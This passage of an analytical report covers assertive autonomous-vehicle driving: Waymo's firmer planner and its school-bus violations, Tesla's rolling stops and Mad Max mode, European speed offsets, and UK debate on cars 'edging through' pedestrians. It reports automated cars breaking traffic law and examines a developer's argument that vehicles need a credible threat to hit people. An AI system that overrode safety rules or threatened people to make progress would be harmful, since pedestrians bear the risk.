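Waymos still brake for people in their way, and the Axios reporter's car stopped abruptly for pedestrians a couple of times. The firmer driving therefore deters only people who don't test whether the cars will stop.

### How to make a planner more assertive

The planner is the software that chooses a car's path and speed. A common design scores many possible paths several times a second for delay, comfort and risk. Engineers can make such a car more assertive everywhere by giving delay more weight, or change particular limits, such as the smallest gap it accepts in traffic.

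Suppose a car is waiting at a stop sign to cross a main street, and crossing takes it 4 seconds. A cautious version goes only if the next car is at least 8 seconds away, which leaves a margin of 4 seconds. A firmer version accepts 6 seconds, which leaves a margin of 2. If cars on the main street arrive at random, the average wait is

(e^(λτ) − 1)/λ − τ

where λ is the number of cars arriving per second and τ is the smallest gap the waiting car accepts, in seconds.

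| Traffic on the main street | Average wait for an 8-second gap | Average wait for a 6-second gap |
|---|---|---|
| 600 cars per hour | 9 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 1,200 cars per hour | 32 seconds | 13 seconds |

The firmer car saves about 4 seconds on the quieter street and 19 on the busier one, where the first driver stuck behind it also saves 19. This fits Ludwick's point that firmness mattered especially in San Francisco because of how busy the city gets. On both streets, firmer driving leaves everybody 2 seconds less to correct a mistake. Real traffic often arrives in bunches from the last set of lights, so the actual waits would differ.

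Waiting time matters most at four-way stops. A human driver needs about a second to notice that a junction is free and set off. If the robotaxi pauses for two seconds to make sure that nobody else is going, another driver will usually go first. A half-second pause is enough to keep its turn, but leaves less time to notice a driver who isn't going to stop.

A car can also creep forward while it waits. This gives its sensors a better view past parked cars and shows other drivers that it intends to go. Some of them will slow down to let it in. But if the car stops creeping whenever somebody holds their speed, regular drivers will learn to hold their speed, as in the essay on chaotic cities discussed earlier.

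Clearance is the space a car keeps on either side. A car 2 metres wide that keeps 60 centimetres per side needs an opening of 3.2 metres, and one that keeps 40 centimetres needs 2.8. If a double-parked van leaves a 3-metre gap, the first car waits for the van to move and the second drives past. This may be the kind of difference Jeffries noticed, although swinging wider over the double yellow line would also have got her past.

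Engineers don't have to set all these values by hand. Waymo (2021) wrote that its software chooses where to wait before a turn at each junction based on its experience there and on how other drivers behave. It also said that its models had learned to "drive like locals". A system trained this way could in principle pick up local bad habits too, but nothing published shows that this explains the reported rolling stops.

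All four settings control when the car starts to move or how close it passes. A company can therefore make a car much less hesitant without changing how it brakes in an emergency to avoid hitting someone.

### A U-turn in San Bruno

One night in September 2025, two police officers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, were looking for drunk drivers. They were talking about how human the Waymos had become when one in front of them made a U-turn at a no-U-turn sign. The officers pulled it over, and a Waymo employee apologized through the car's speaker and promised to look into it.

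The officers could not give anyone a ticket, because California had no way to cite a car without a driver. Claims Journal's *Watch It, Uber* (2025) reported that a new state law would soon let police issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" instead. Such a notice applies to a broken rule, so it gives operators a reason to stop their cars from making illegal U-turns and rolling stops, but not from taking their turn at junctions.

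The published accounts don't establish whether the new driving style caused the U-turn. The software may have missed the sign or used an outdated map, or it may have weighed the rule against the delay and turned anyway. Only the last would be deliberate assertiveness, and Waymo told Bindley that it does not intentionally program its cars to bend rules. In *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, Wilkins blames the new style for a Waymo driving past a red light into a police standoff, but he gives no evidence beyond the timing.

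### Why Waymos passed stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), after media reports about a Waymo in Atlanta. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 more cases, according to an email from NHTSA, Topka's *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025). The district had also asked Waymo to stop driving while children were being picked up and dropped off, but Waymo refused.

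NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation for why a car would stop for a school bus and then drive off while children were boarding. Waymo's software includes features that keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus, and drove the car on to get out of the way.

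According to Waymo, the cars broke the law because they gave too much weight to staying out of the way. Ludwick gave a similar reason for the firmer style, that Waymos should obstruct others less. But the features that made the cars defer to buses already existed, and according to the notice, the new predictions triggered them at the wrong time. The notice doesn't mention the assertiveness programme.

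The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, effectively the whole fleet. Waymo updated them all between November 5 and 17, 2025, and filed the notice in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions connected with the fault. The fix prioritizes staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way.

This did not end the problem. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four more violations in Austin by late January 2026. One of them had a different cause, which the federal National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. It then queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered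 "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did.

The car was cautious in this case, but the human it consulted was wrong. A driver behind a Waymo in such a situation sees it only stop, wait and then break the law, and can't distinguish this from impatience.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymos to check whether the company's software fix for school bus violations was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that the total number is not public and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

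The monthly rate of incidents could have fallen even though most of them came after the fix, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months. If, for example, 40 of 100 incidents happened in those two months and 60 in the eleven months that followed, the rate would have fallen from 20 a month to between 5 and 6. Still, a substantial number of violations occurred after the fix.

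Waymo also says its cars do better around school buses than human drivers do, and notes that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 violations a year. But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymos, so a fair comparison would need to account for how often each group met a stopped bus, which CBS News doesn't report.

### The child in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, summarized in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the girl got out of the last car in a queue of five and quickly crossed the road in front of it. The Waymo was travelling at 17 miles per hour and braked before it hit her. She had minor injuries.

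Waymo said that its car had slowed to under 6 mph by the time it hit the child, and that, according to its own model, a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph (quoted in Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). This comparison covers how to react to a child who has already appeared, but not how fast to drive past a queue of parents' cars outside a school.

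Small differences in that speed matter a lot. Braking equally hard over the same distance reduces the square of a car's speed by the same amount, whatever its starting speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces the square by 253 (289 minus 36), and the square root of 253 is about 16. On these rough figures, a car doing about 16 mph would have stopped just before it reached her.

NHTSA's investigation covers how the car is meant to behave in school zones at drop-off times. Unlike the remote assistant's mistake, the car's speed there is a matter of caution. But nothing published so far shows that Waymo raised that speed as part of its move to firmer driving.

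### Crash rates before and after the change

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It counts 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82 percent. For crashes with a serious injury or worse, it reports a reduction of 95 percent.

Waymo's figures come from the crash reports that US operators have to file with NHTSA. The human figures come from police reports in the same areas, excluding freeways, and Waymo weights them towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Many minor injuries are never reported to the police, so Waymo also adjusts the human injury rate upwards, assuming that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. The true share may vary from city to city, which makes the 82 percent less exact than it looks. The human figures also include drunk and distracted drivers,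 so the comparison doesn't show how Waymo compares with sober, attentive drivers.

Independent research supports the general picture. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. For crashes with injuries, Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) gives the institute's figure as 81 percent fewer, close to Waymo's own. The advantage in San Francisco was much smaller, at 35 percent fewer police-reportable crashes. In Austin the rate was 4 percent higher than for human drivers, but Collision Repair Mag notes that this is based on only about 555,000 miles. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

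This research cannot settle whether firmer driving is as safe as the old style, because the data end too early. Teoh and colleagues' data end in 2024. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), the main peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers, uses data that end in January 2025, several months before the press noticed the change. Waymo's current figures include the firmer cars, but they pool every software release since the service began, so they don't separate the firmer driving from the old style.

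Readers can make a rough comparison by subtracting an earlier edition of Waymo's figures, which covered driving through December 2025, from the June 2026 edition.

| Crashes with a reported injury | Through December 2025 | Added by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 170.7 million | 100.6 million |
| All crashes (approximate) | 122 | 61 |
| All crashes per million miles | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Front-to-rear | 57 | 31 |
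| Side-to-side with another vehicle | 10 | 2 |
| With a pedestrian | 5 | 2 |
| Secondary, following an earlier collision | 11 | 12 |

The overall rate fell slightly, but the drop could easily be chance. If closer passing or quicker starts at crosswalks had caused many more injuries, side-to-side and pedestrian crashes should have risen, but they did not. Secondary crashes nearly doubled per mile, but there were too few to rule out chance. Front-to-rear crashes per mile hardly changed, so there is no sign that firmer cars are much less likely to surprise the driver behind.

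The subtraction has several weaknesses. The later edition adds Atlanta, including miles driven there in 2025, though the result is still about 0.6 crashes per million miles without Atlanta. The mix of cities also shifted. More importantly, the left-hand column doesn't cover only the period before the change, because people were already noticing firmer driving by June 2025.

Earlier data helps a little in judging whether firmer driving led to more injuries. By mid-2025, Waymo had driven 96 million miles, according to EVMagz, and eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* (2025) gives the reduction in injury crashes at that point as 80 percent. A year later the reduction was 82 percent, and nearly two thirds of the miles used to calculate it were driven after mid-2025. A large increase in injuries would have lowered that figure, but other improvements could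 hide a small increase, since the same updates that made the cars firmer may also have made them better at detecting people.

Crash rates also don't show whether other drivers take the firmer cars' turns less often. To show that, Waymo would have to publish the forced-stop rate suggested earlier for each software release.

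## Tesla's rolling stops and Mad Max mode

Waymo sets one driving style for its whole fleet, but Tesla lets each owner choose from several. Tesla's software, sold as Full Self-Driving (FSD), is driver assistance, so it steers and brakes while a human remains responsible for the driving. In 2022, Tesla recalled an option that let cars roll through stop signs. In 2025, it released a profile called Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often.

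### Seven conditions for not stopping

Tesla introduced rolling stops in October 2020, in a test version of FSD. According to Tesla's description in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a car would roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if seven conditions held. The driver had to have enabled the function in the profile settings, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph. The software had to detect no relevant moving cars near the junction, and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. It also needed a clear enough view, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition failed, the car stopped completely.

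The menu offered Chill, Average and Assertive profiles. Motor Authority's *Tesla recalls almost 54,000 vehicles due to self-driving system* names only Assertive as allowing rolling stops. The Drive's *Tesla Recalls 54,000 Cars With FSD Beta for Rolling Through Stop Signs* names both Average and Assertive, and is probably right because it quotes the car's description of the profiles.

Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 and then agreed to disable the rolling-stop feature in all 53,822 cars through a software update. It knew of no collisions or injuries. Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote that there were "no safety issues", because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if it had a clear view (Insurance Journal (2022)). He has a point about the speed, since even at 5.6 mph a car that brakes hard stops within half a metre. But the feature also saved little time, because braking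 from 5.6 mph to zero and speeding up again adds little more than a second, plus however long the car stands still.

Tesla's rolling-stop feature could not have kept people from exploiting the car's caution, because it switched off whenever the software detected someone who might take the car's turn. The feature was most dangerous to people the cameras had missed, since a full stop would have given the software and the driver another moment to notice them.

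The best argument for rolling stops is that a full stop may surprise a driver behind who expects the car ahead to roll, as Goodall's rear-end crash figures suggest. But Tesla didn't specify whether a car close behind counted as a "relevant moving car". If it did, the Tesla would have come to a full stop whenever a car was close behind, so the feature wouldn't have prevented that surprise.

### From Assertive to Mad Max

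Tesla tested a Mad Max setting in 2018 for Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system, but dropped it after an outcry. The company brought the name back on October 16, 2025, for a driving profile with "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than HURRY", another profile, according to release notes quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*. A slow profile called Sloth is at the other end of the menu.

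According to Particle.news' *U.S. Auto Regulator Seeks Details on Tesla’s ‘Mad Max’ FSD Mode*, owners posted videos of FSD driving at 85 mph on 65 mph highways, and in one case at 65 mph in a 35 mph zone. People tend to post their most striking drives, so these videos don't show how the mode usually behaves. But Tesla shared a post praising Mad Max for weaving "through traffic at an incredible pace" (Carrier Management (2025)).

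CarExpert's *US authority issues recall for Tesla's rolling stop feature* notes that the old Assertive profile also changed lanes more often and followed the car in front more closely. Following closely protects the car against one kind of exploitation, because it leaves less room for other drivers to cut in. Frequent lane changes exploit other drivers' caution, because the Tesla moves into gaps they leave for safety. If the other cars are robotaxis that drop back each time to restore the gap, a Mad Max driver can do this repeatedly.

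### What NHTSA is investigating

NHTSA asked Tesla for information about Mad Max mode in October 2025. The agency added that the human behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for driving the car and obeying traffic laws. No result was public as of November 2026.

NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened a separate, wider investigation of FSD on October 7, nine days before the release of Mad Max, so the new mode can't have caused the incidents that prompted the investigation. It covers about 2.9 million vehicles and began with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most of the reports describe cars that ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. These look like software errors rather than a driving style that the driver had asked for.

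In December 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla a list of questions, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). By then the agency had received 62 complaints from the public. The request covers traffic signals, signs, lane markings and railway crossings, but doesn't mention speeding. NHTSA asked for 33 details about each incident, including the software version and the timing of any alert, but not which profile the driver had selected. It also requested vehicle logs, which might include the profile.

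La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026) still listed these violations among Tesla's regulatory problems in October 2026. There is no sign that NHTSA has closed the investigation or moved it beyond the first stage, a preliminary evaluation. A separate investigation into how FSD handles glare and dust, unrelated to driving profiles, reached the second stage in March 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

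NHTSA's statement about the driver doesn't settle whether Mad Max is defective. In 2022, drivers were also responsible for their cars and had enabled rolling stops themselves, yet Tesla still had to recall the feature. The wider investigation also covers whether drivers have enough time to react when FSD does something unexpected. A driver who chooses Mad Max agrees to the speed but doesn't approve each lane change, and the higher speed leaves less time to react. A car at 85 mph covers 76 metres in two seconds, 18 more than at 65 mph.

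Tesla's robotaxis have no driver to hold responsible. In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), which alleges that these cars speed past schools. It lists four incidents and no crashes. Infobae's *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite* (2026), citing the news site Electrek, points out that Tesla alone determines how fast a robotaxi drives past a school, whereas Mad Max is used only if a driver selects it.

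### The owner's time and other people's risk

An owner who picks a faster profile arrives sooner, but other people bear part of the risk. Driving at 45 km/h instead of 30 saves 40 seconds per kilometre. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 8 metres ahead and the car immediately brakes at 7 metres per second squared. A car travelling at 30 km/h stops in time, but one travelling at 45 hits the pedestrian at about 24 km/h. The impact could seriously injure the pedestrian but would probably leave the people in the car unharmed. On a motorway the owner has more reason to be careful, because a crash at 85 mph can kill the people in the car too.

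The owner may also have to pay a fine or damages, but only after being caught or crashing. Most owners will never learn from experience whether their profile is dangerous. If Mad Max doubled the crash rate from one per 500,000 miles to one per 250,000, an owner who drove 10,000 miles a year would still average 25 years between crashes. A robotaxi operator would notice the difference within months, because it sees the crashes of its whole fleet.

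### What to expect from an unknown Tesla

A pedestrian can't see which profile a Tesla is using, or even whether the software is on, so they can only go by the average behavior of all the cars they might meet. The example below uses invented numbers, because Tesla doesn't appear to have published how each profile treats pedestrians. It assumes that FSD is driving every car and counts a car as failing to give way if it is going too fast to stop.

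| Profile | Share of cars | Fails to give way | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sloth | 30% | Never | 0% |
| Standard | 60% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.06% |
| Mad Max | 10% | 1 in 20 | 0.50% |
| Unknown car | 100% | About 1 in 180 | 0.56% |

Cars in Mad Max mode make up a tenth of the total but account for almost nine tenths of the risk. The average risk doesn't describe any of the three profiles well.

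As before, a pedestrian is better off waiting if the risk is greater than T/C. Suppose someone would save 5 seconds by stepping out and counts a collision as a loss of 500 seconds. Her threshold is 1 percent, so she would wait for a car that she knew was in Mad Max mode. But she steps out when she doesn't know the car's mode, and one time in ten she faces five times the risk she would accept. Someone who counts a collision as a loss of 2,500 seconds has a threshold of 0.2 percent. He waits for every car, although he would step out in front of nine in ten of them if he knew their modes.

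With a more realistic value of a million seconds for a collision, even a few aggressive cars would deter people who knew the odds. If all the other cars always stopped, more than one Mad Max car in 10,000 would push the average risk above the threshold of five in a million.

To a pedestrian, this mix of profiles works much like a mixed strategy, except that each car's behaviour depends on its owner's setting rather than on a random draw at the crossing. Nobody has chosen the overall probability of each behaviour, and it changes whenever owners change their settings. Sloth owners benefit from the mix because pedestrians who fear a Mad Max car will wait for Sloth cars too.

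Pedestrians get some information from how a car approaches. Suppose eight in ten Mad Max cars arrive noticeably fast, but only one in ten other cars do. Almost half of the fast cars are then in Mad Max mode, and the risk from a fast car is about 2.4 percent, so the woman with the 1 percent threshold would wait. Neighbours can also learn how a particular car drives if it passes every morning, at least until its owner changes the profile.

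### Speed settings in Europe

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved a European version of FSD in April 2026. Its software differs from the American version's and has no Sloth or Mad Max, only a simpler maximum speed setting. But a function called Speed Offset still let drivers set a maximum up to 50 percent above the limit the software had recognized. That is a larger margin than the 31 percent by which the Teslas filmed at 85 mph on 65 mph highways were exceeding the limit.

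In September, the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, called on EU countries to reject the speed offset function (*Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules*, 2026). According to Auto.cz's *Tesla FSD znovu naráží na rychlostní limity*, the group argues that UN Regulation 171 prohibits driver-assistance systems from letting drivers set a default offset above the speed limit. Playtech.ro's *Tesla renunță la posibilitatea de a seta viteze cu 50% peste limită* reports that Sweden also wanted Tesla to remove the option, and that Germany made its support for EU-wide approval conditional on changes to the maximum speed and the product's name.

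On November 3, RDW approved Tesla's request to cut the maximum offset to 10 percent. UA.News' *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe* adds that the setting now returns to zero every time the car starts. Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. The table shows how the change affects speed and braking distance, assuming the same hard braking as before.

| Speed limit | Old maximum | New maximum | Braking distance at the limit, old maximum and new maximum |
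|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 45 km/h | 33 km/h | 5 m, 11 m, 6 m |
| 50 km/h | 75 km/h | 55 km/h | 14 m, 31 m, 17 m |
| 100 km/h | 150 km/h | 110 km/h | 55 m, 124 m, 67 m |

At 33 km/h, the car would have stopped for the pedestrian who stepped out 8 metres ahead. The owner now saves about 11 seconds per kilometre instead of 40.

Under ETSC's reading of the regulation, even a 10 percent offset could be illegal. Tesla might reply that an offset that resets to zero at every start isn't a default. The cap also works only if the software detects the correct speed limit. In a Belgian test that didn't involve Speed Offset, FSD repeatedly used the wrong speed in 30 km/h zones. If it treated a 30 km/h zone as a 50 km/h zone, the new cap would still allow 55 km/h.

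Ten EU countries had accepted the system by November. According to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), the member states may vote on EU-wide approval on December 15.

### Keeping up with traffic

People who defend exceeding the speed limit usually argue that a car that keeps up with traffic is safer and feels more natural than one that everybody has to overtake. RDW cited safety and traffic flow as its reasons for the original 50 percent margin. A second European function, Contextual Max Speed, adjusts the car's maximum speed to its surroundings. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom, says that the car adapts to other traffic when the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate, and that this departs from current law.

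ETSC accepts that software can use a road's layout to help work out the speed limit, but objects to using the speed of other cars, because speeding drivers are a poor guide to what is allowed. If such software became common, the cars would also increasingly copy each other, and nothing in the traffic would bring them back to the limit.

The defence is also much stronger for a car that matches the traffic than for one that passes it. Suppose traffic on a 65 mph highway moves at 70 mph, with 20 cars per mile in the next lane. A car that obeys the limit is 5 mph slower than the others, so 100 of them overtake it in an hour. A car doing 85 is 15 mph faster and overtakes 300. If driving at the limit is dangerous because of differences in speed, Mad Max at 85 makes the problem worse.

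Crash data could test this, but Tesla's public claims are too general. A letter published by Senator Markey's office urges NHTSA to examine those claims, including its finance chief's reported statement that a car using FSD was "10x safer" than a human-driven one. Even if that were true of FSD as a whole, it wouldn't show that Mad Max was as safe as Sloth. Crash rates for each profile would help, but people who choose Mad Max probably also differ from other users in where they drive and how closely they supervise the car. A fairer test would compare the same owners on the same roads before and after they switched profiles.

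## The British question whether a car may edge through pedestrians

The dispute over Tesla's speed offset was about how far software may exceed a written limit, which the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission had asked about in their November 2018 consultation paper. In Question 42 of the same chapter, they asked whether a driverless car might ever be programmed to "edge through" pedestrians, at some risk of injury to anyone who stayed put. Parliament has since passed an Act on self-driving vehicles without settling the matter.

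### How the Commissions came to ask

Developers wanted road rules precise enough to turn into code. FiveAI, a self-driving software company, had proposed a "Digital Highway Code", a machine-readable set of traffic laws with exceptions, such as when a car may cross a centre line to get around an obstacle. The Commissions thought such a code might be desirable but would be extremely difficult to write. Human drivers handle exceptions with common sense, and prosecutors ignore many minor breaches. So the Commissions picked three cases to start with: mounting the pavement, exceeding the speed limit and edging through pedestrians.

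The third case arose from reports of pedestrians blocking automated vehicles. The Commissions cited the work of Fox and colleagues, in which a car that never threatens a collision always ends up yielding, and the fear that a group might trap a car. They then considered what human drivers do on a busy shopping street. A driver who has right of way may creep forward, and people move because there is a small risk that the car will touch them if they stay put. The Commissions thought this might be acceptable in some contexts.

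In other situations, a car clearly shouldn't edge through pedestrians. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, forbids road users to cut across troop columns, files of schoolchildren with someone in charge, and other processions. A car also shouldn't push into a group gathered around a casualty. A human driver would usually understand the situation, but software might detect only a group of stationary people. One suggestion was to allow edging only if a person in the car took responsibility for it.

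In a summary of the paper, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission extend the casualty example. Suppose a car is creeping toward somebody lying in its path whom it has not detected, and bystanders are shouting for it to stop. It would seem wrong for the person in the driving seat to do nothing. But a legal duty to step in might weaken the principle that developers must make the car safe without human help, and people who hadn't been watching the road might make things worse by intervening. The Commissions call the issue finely balanced.

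### A few miles an hour over the limit

Police guidelines in Britain advise a fixed penalty only for drivers who exceed the limit by at least 10 percent plus 2 mph, which is 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. Question 41 was whether software should ever be allowed to use that margin. Speeding within it might help a car overtake quickly and avoid a collision, slow down gently on reaching a lower limit, or keep up with traffic.

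Even a speed limit is hard to code. The Commissions describe an American experiment in which 52 programmers wrote software to count the speeding violations in a record of a drive of just over an hour. Their counts ranged from 0 to 932.

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission published their analysis of the responses in June 2019. Of the 123 people and organisations who answered this question, about 60 said that automated vehicles should never speed, and a similar number would allow it within the tolerance in some situations. The RAC, a motoring organisation, had polled 2,201 motorists, whose views might differ from those of pedestrians. Of these motorists, 68 percent would let the cars speed to keep traffic flowing, and 85 percent would let them speed for safety.

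The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety objected that the police tolerate some speeding because measuring equipment is imprecise and because they concentrate on serious offences, and that this tolerance doesn't give anyone permission to speed. The Transport Systems Catapult expected manufacturers to compete by using the whole margin, which would make 35 mph the real limit. A car at 35 mph has 36 percent more kinetic energy than one at 30 mph.

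Edging raises the same difficulty. The police will probably take no interest in a human driver who creeps into a crowd without hurting anyone, but a manufacturer would have to decide on the behaviour in advance and install it in every car.

### Who was against edging and who was for it

Of the 125 respondents to question 42, around 60 were strongly against edging and around 30 argued for it, mostly with conditions. The rest did not clearly take either position. These numbers are a poor guide to public opinion, because respondents chose to take part and a national charity counted the same as one individual. Some found the question shocking. Bob Downie called it "crazy", and David Hunter felt it was like asking whether automated vehicles should be able to hit pedestrians.

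Charles Fox gave the strongest support, telling the Commissions that a vehicle must be able to carry out a credible threat to hit people, or "inflict some other negative utility" on them, to make any progress. He said it would hardly ever have to carry out the threat, but its software must include some small probability of doing so. This is the reasoning behind Sequential Chicken, the model described earlier.

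The claim is too strong as a description of real streets, because Waymo runs a taxi service with cars that brake for people in their way. Fox's wording also allows for penalties other than a collision. Even if a car does need a threat, that doesn't mean the threat has to be injury.

Wayve, another developer, expected that edging would probably be necessary in most urban centres because of how people already behave there, but it wanted public engagement and rigorous testing first. Its position was more modest than Fox's, since a car can edge forward without ever being programmed to hit anyone. Wayve rejected driving onto the pavement just to keep traffic moving, possibly because people there, unlike those in the road, aren't blocking the car.

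FiveAI argued that a car might edge through a crowd perfectly safely, because passing closer to people doesn't necessarily make an injury proportionally more likely. But it thought that pedestrians who didn't move away should expect some risk of injury, as they should with a human driver. Both FiveAI and the law firm Mills & Reeve stressed that these encounters would happen at low speed.

The problem with this argument is that some people can't move out of the way. DeafblindUK said that edging would be acceptable only if the sensors stopped the car before it touched anyone who was deaf, blind or unable to get out of the way. A respondent to a poll by Disability Equality Scotland asked what would happen to wheelchair users trying to propel themselves when a car started to push through. The Disabled Persons Transport Advisory Committee, commenting on automated vehicles in general, recalled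 the unease caused by "shared space" streets, where drivers and pedestrians rely on eye contact. It did not want driverless cars to bring back that uncertainty.

Sustrans, a charity that promotes walking and cycling, called the proposal unacceptable and an example of how car travel dominates British transport policy. It wanted automated vehicles always to stop for people in the carriageway, which would turn the cautious default into a legal guarantee. John Parkin, a professor who also opposed edging, said it would give a vehicle rights equal to or greater than those of humans. His comparison leaves out the vehicle's human passengers, although a delay usually matters less to them than an injury does to a pedestrian.

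The Freight Transport Association suggested letting a car edge forward only when the pedestrians were moving, since they could then move past it. This would protect an injured person lying on the ground. But anyone could then block a car indefinitely by standing still, and a blind person who is walking may still not know which way to go.

### Edging forward and making contact

Apollo Vehicle Safety, a consultancy, distinguished between edging forward to encourage pedestrians to give way and deliberately letting a vehicle make contact with one. It thought deliberate contact was unlikely ever to be acceptable.

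A car can edge towards pedestrians without being programmed to injure them, provided it is slow enough to stop short of anyone standing still. Suppose it creeps forward at 1 metre per second, takes 0.3 seconds to react, and then brakes at 3 metres per second squared. It travels 30 centimetres before braking and about 17 while braking, so it stops within half a metre. At 2 metres per second, it needs nearly 1.3 metres. Somebody could still stumble into its path at the last moment.

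Question 42 blurred this distinction by including a chance of injury in its description of edging. Some of the 60 opponents may have been objecting to the risk of injury rather than to the edging itself. DeafblindUK's condition, for example, is compatible with a car that edges forward but always stops before contact.

How well such a car would work depends on why people are in its way. Shoppers walking past a car park exit may not notice that a car is waiting to leave until it creeps forward. Moving aside takes them perhaps a second, so most would probably let it out even if they knew it would never touch them. People who have surrounded a car to frighten its passengers already know that the passengers want to get away, and if they also know that the car always stops, they can stay where they are. Fox's threat would give them a reason to move, but only because the car might drive into them.

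### Warnings, water and other routes

Amey, an infrastructure company, proposed an alarm or spoken message like the one on a reversing lorry. Weightmans, a law firm, wanted a car without a responsible person on board to sound a warning and start recording before it moved forward. A warning is cheap to add and helps people who haven't noticed the car. It doesn't help deaf people, and a blind person may hear it without knowing where to step. A street full of such cars would be noisy, and people might learn to ignore the warnings. The recording could show whether the car had behaved properly.

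Apollo suggested increasingly strident sounds or spraying water ahead of the vehicle, but said it was trying to provoke debate. As with the close approaches that Camara and Fox suggest, a car could spray water every time without seriously injuring anyone. But the spray would also soak a person whose wheelchair was stuck, and the water could freeze on the road in winter. Some children would probably step out on purpose to trigger the spray.

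The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers preferred that the car use location data and traffic alerts to avoid areas with large numbers of pedestrians. Weightmans thought that wireless links to other vehicles and to roadside equipment should let cars avoid demonstrations, football crowds or an injured person in the road. Rerouting spares people on the original street from threat or delay, though the passengers may have a longer trip. It works best for crowds that can be predicted or reported in time. It doesn't help a car that is already surrounded, or one whose passenger wants to be dropped off outside a stadium. If cars always avoided crowds, a group could also keep them out of a street by gathering there regularly.

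Many respondents, including the Automobile Association, the Crown Prosecution Service and Cycling UK, wanted the car to hand control to a human. The Commissions had proposed a "user-in-charge", who doesn't drive while the software is driving but must be qualified and fit to take over. Because the crowd has already stopped the car, this person has time to see that the group is a funeral procession, or to ask someone what has happened. This makes it less of a problem that, as a common objection to handovers holds, a person who has been reading can't safely take control of a moving car at short notice.

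But a robotaxi may have nobody on board who can drive. A remote operator could decide instead, but might make a mistake, like the Waymo assistant who failed to recognise a school bus. Whoever takes over still has to decide whether to edge forward, and the people in front face much the same risk if they do.

### Making it an offence to obstruct a car

Several respondents wanted to punish pedestrians who obstruct automated vehicles. The Transport Systems Catapult compared this to American laws against jaywalking, which restrict where people may cross the road. Kennedys, a law firm, suggested penalties for people who deliberately obstruct traffic. Both organisations pointed out that the vehicles could record the evidence. Andrew Catlin, responding as an individual, proposed a pedestrian offence equivalent to careless and inconsiderate driving. He was thinking of children or adults who step into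 the road for fun and force an emergency stop that hurts nobody outside the vehicle but causes its passengers great discomfort.

Section 137 of the Highways Act 1980 makes it an offence in England and Wales to wilfully obstruct free passage along a highway. Courts have convicted protesters under it, including for blocking traffic by standing on a crossing. In 2018, the Commissions thought it would also cover someone who deliberately blocked an automated vehicle by standing in front of it, but not necessarily someone who stepped out and made it stop for a moment. Scotland had no equivalent offence and relied on more general ones, such as placing something on a road so as to obstruct it.

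The gap therefore includes the pedestrian in Millard-Ball's prediction, who steps out to save a few seconds. Even weak enforcement would deter her in theory. If she values her time at £15 an hour, five seconds are worth about 2 pence, so a £50 fine would outweigh the time saved even if only one offence in 2,000 led to a fine. But the police would have to identify her from a video and prove that she wasn't just careless. Some protesters who block cars may also want to be arrested.

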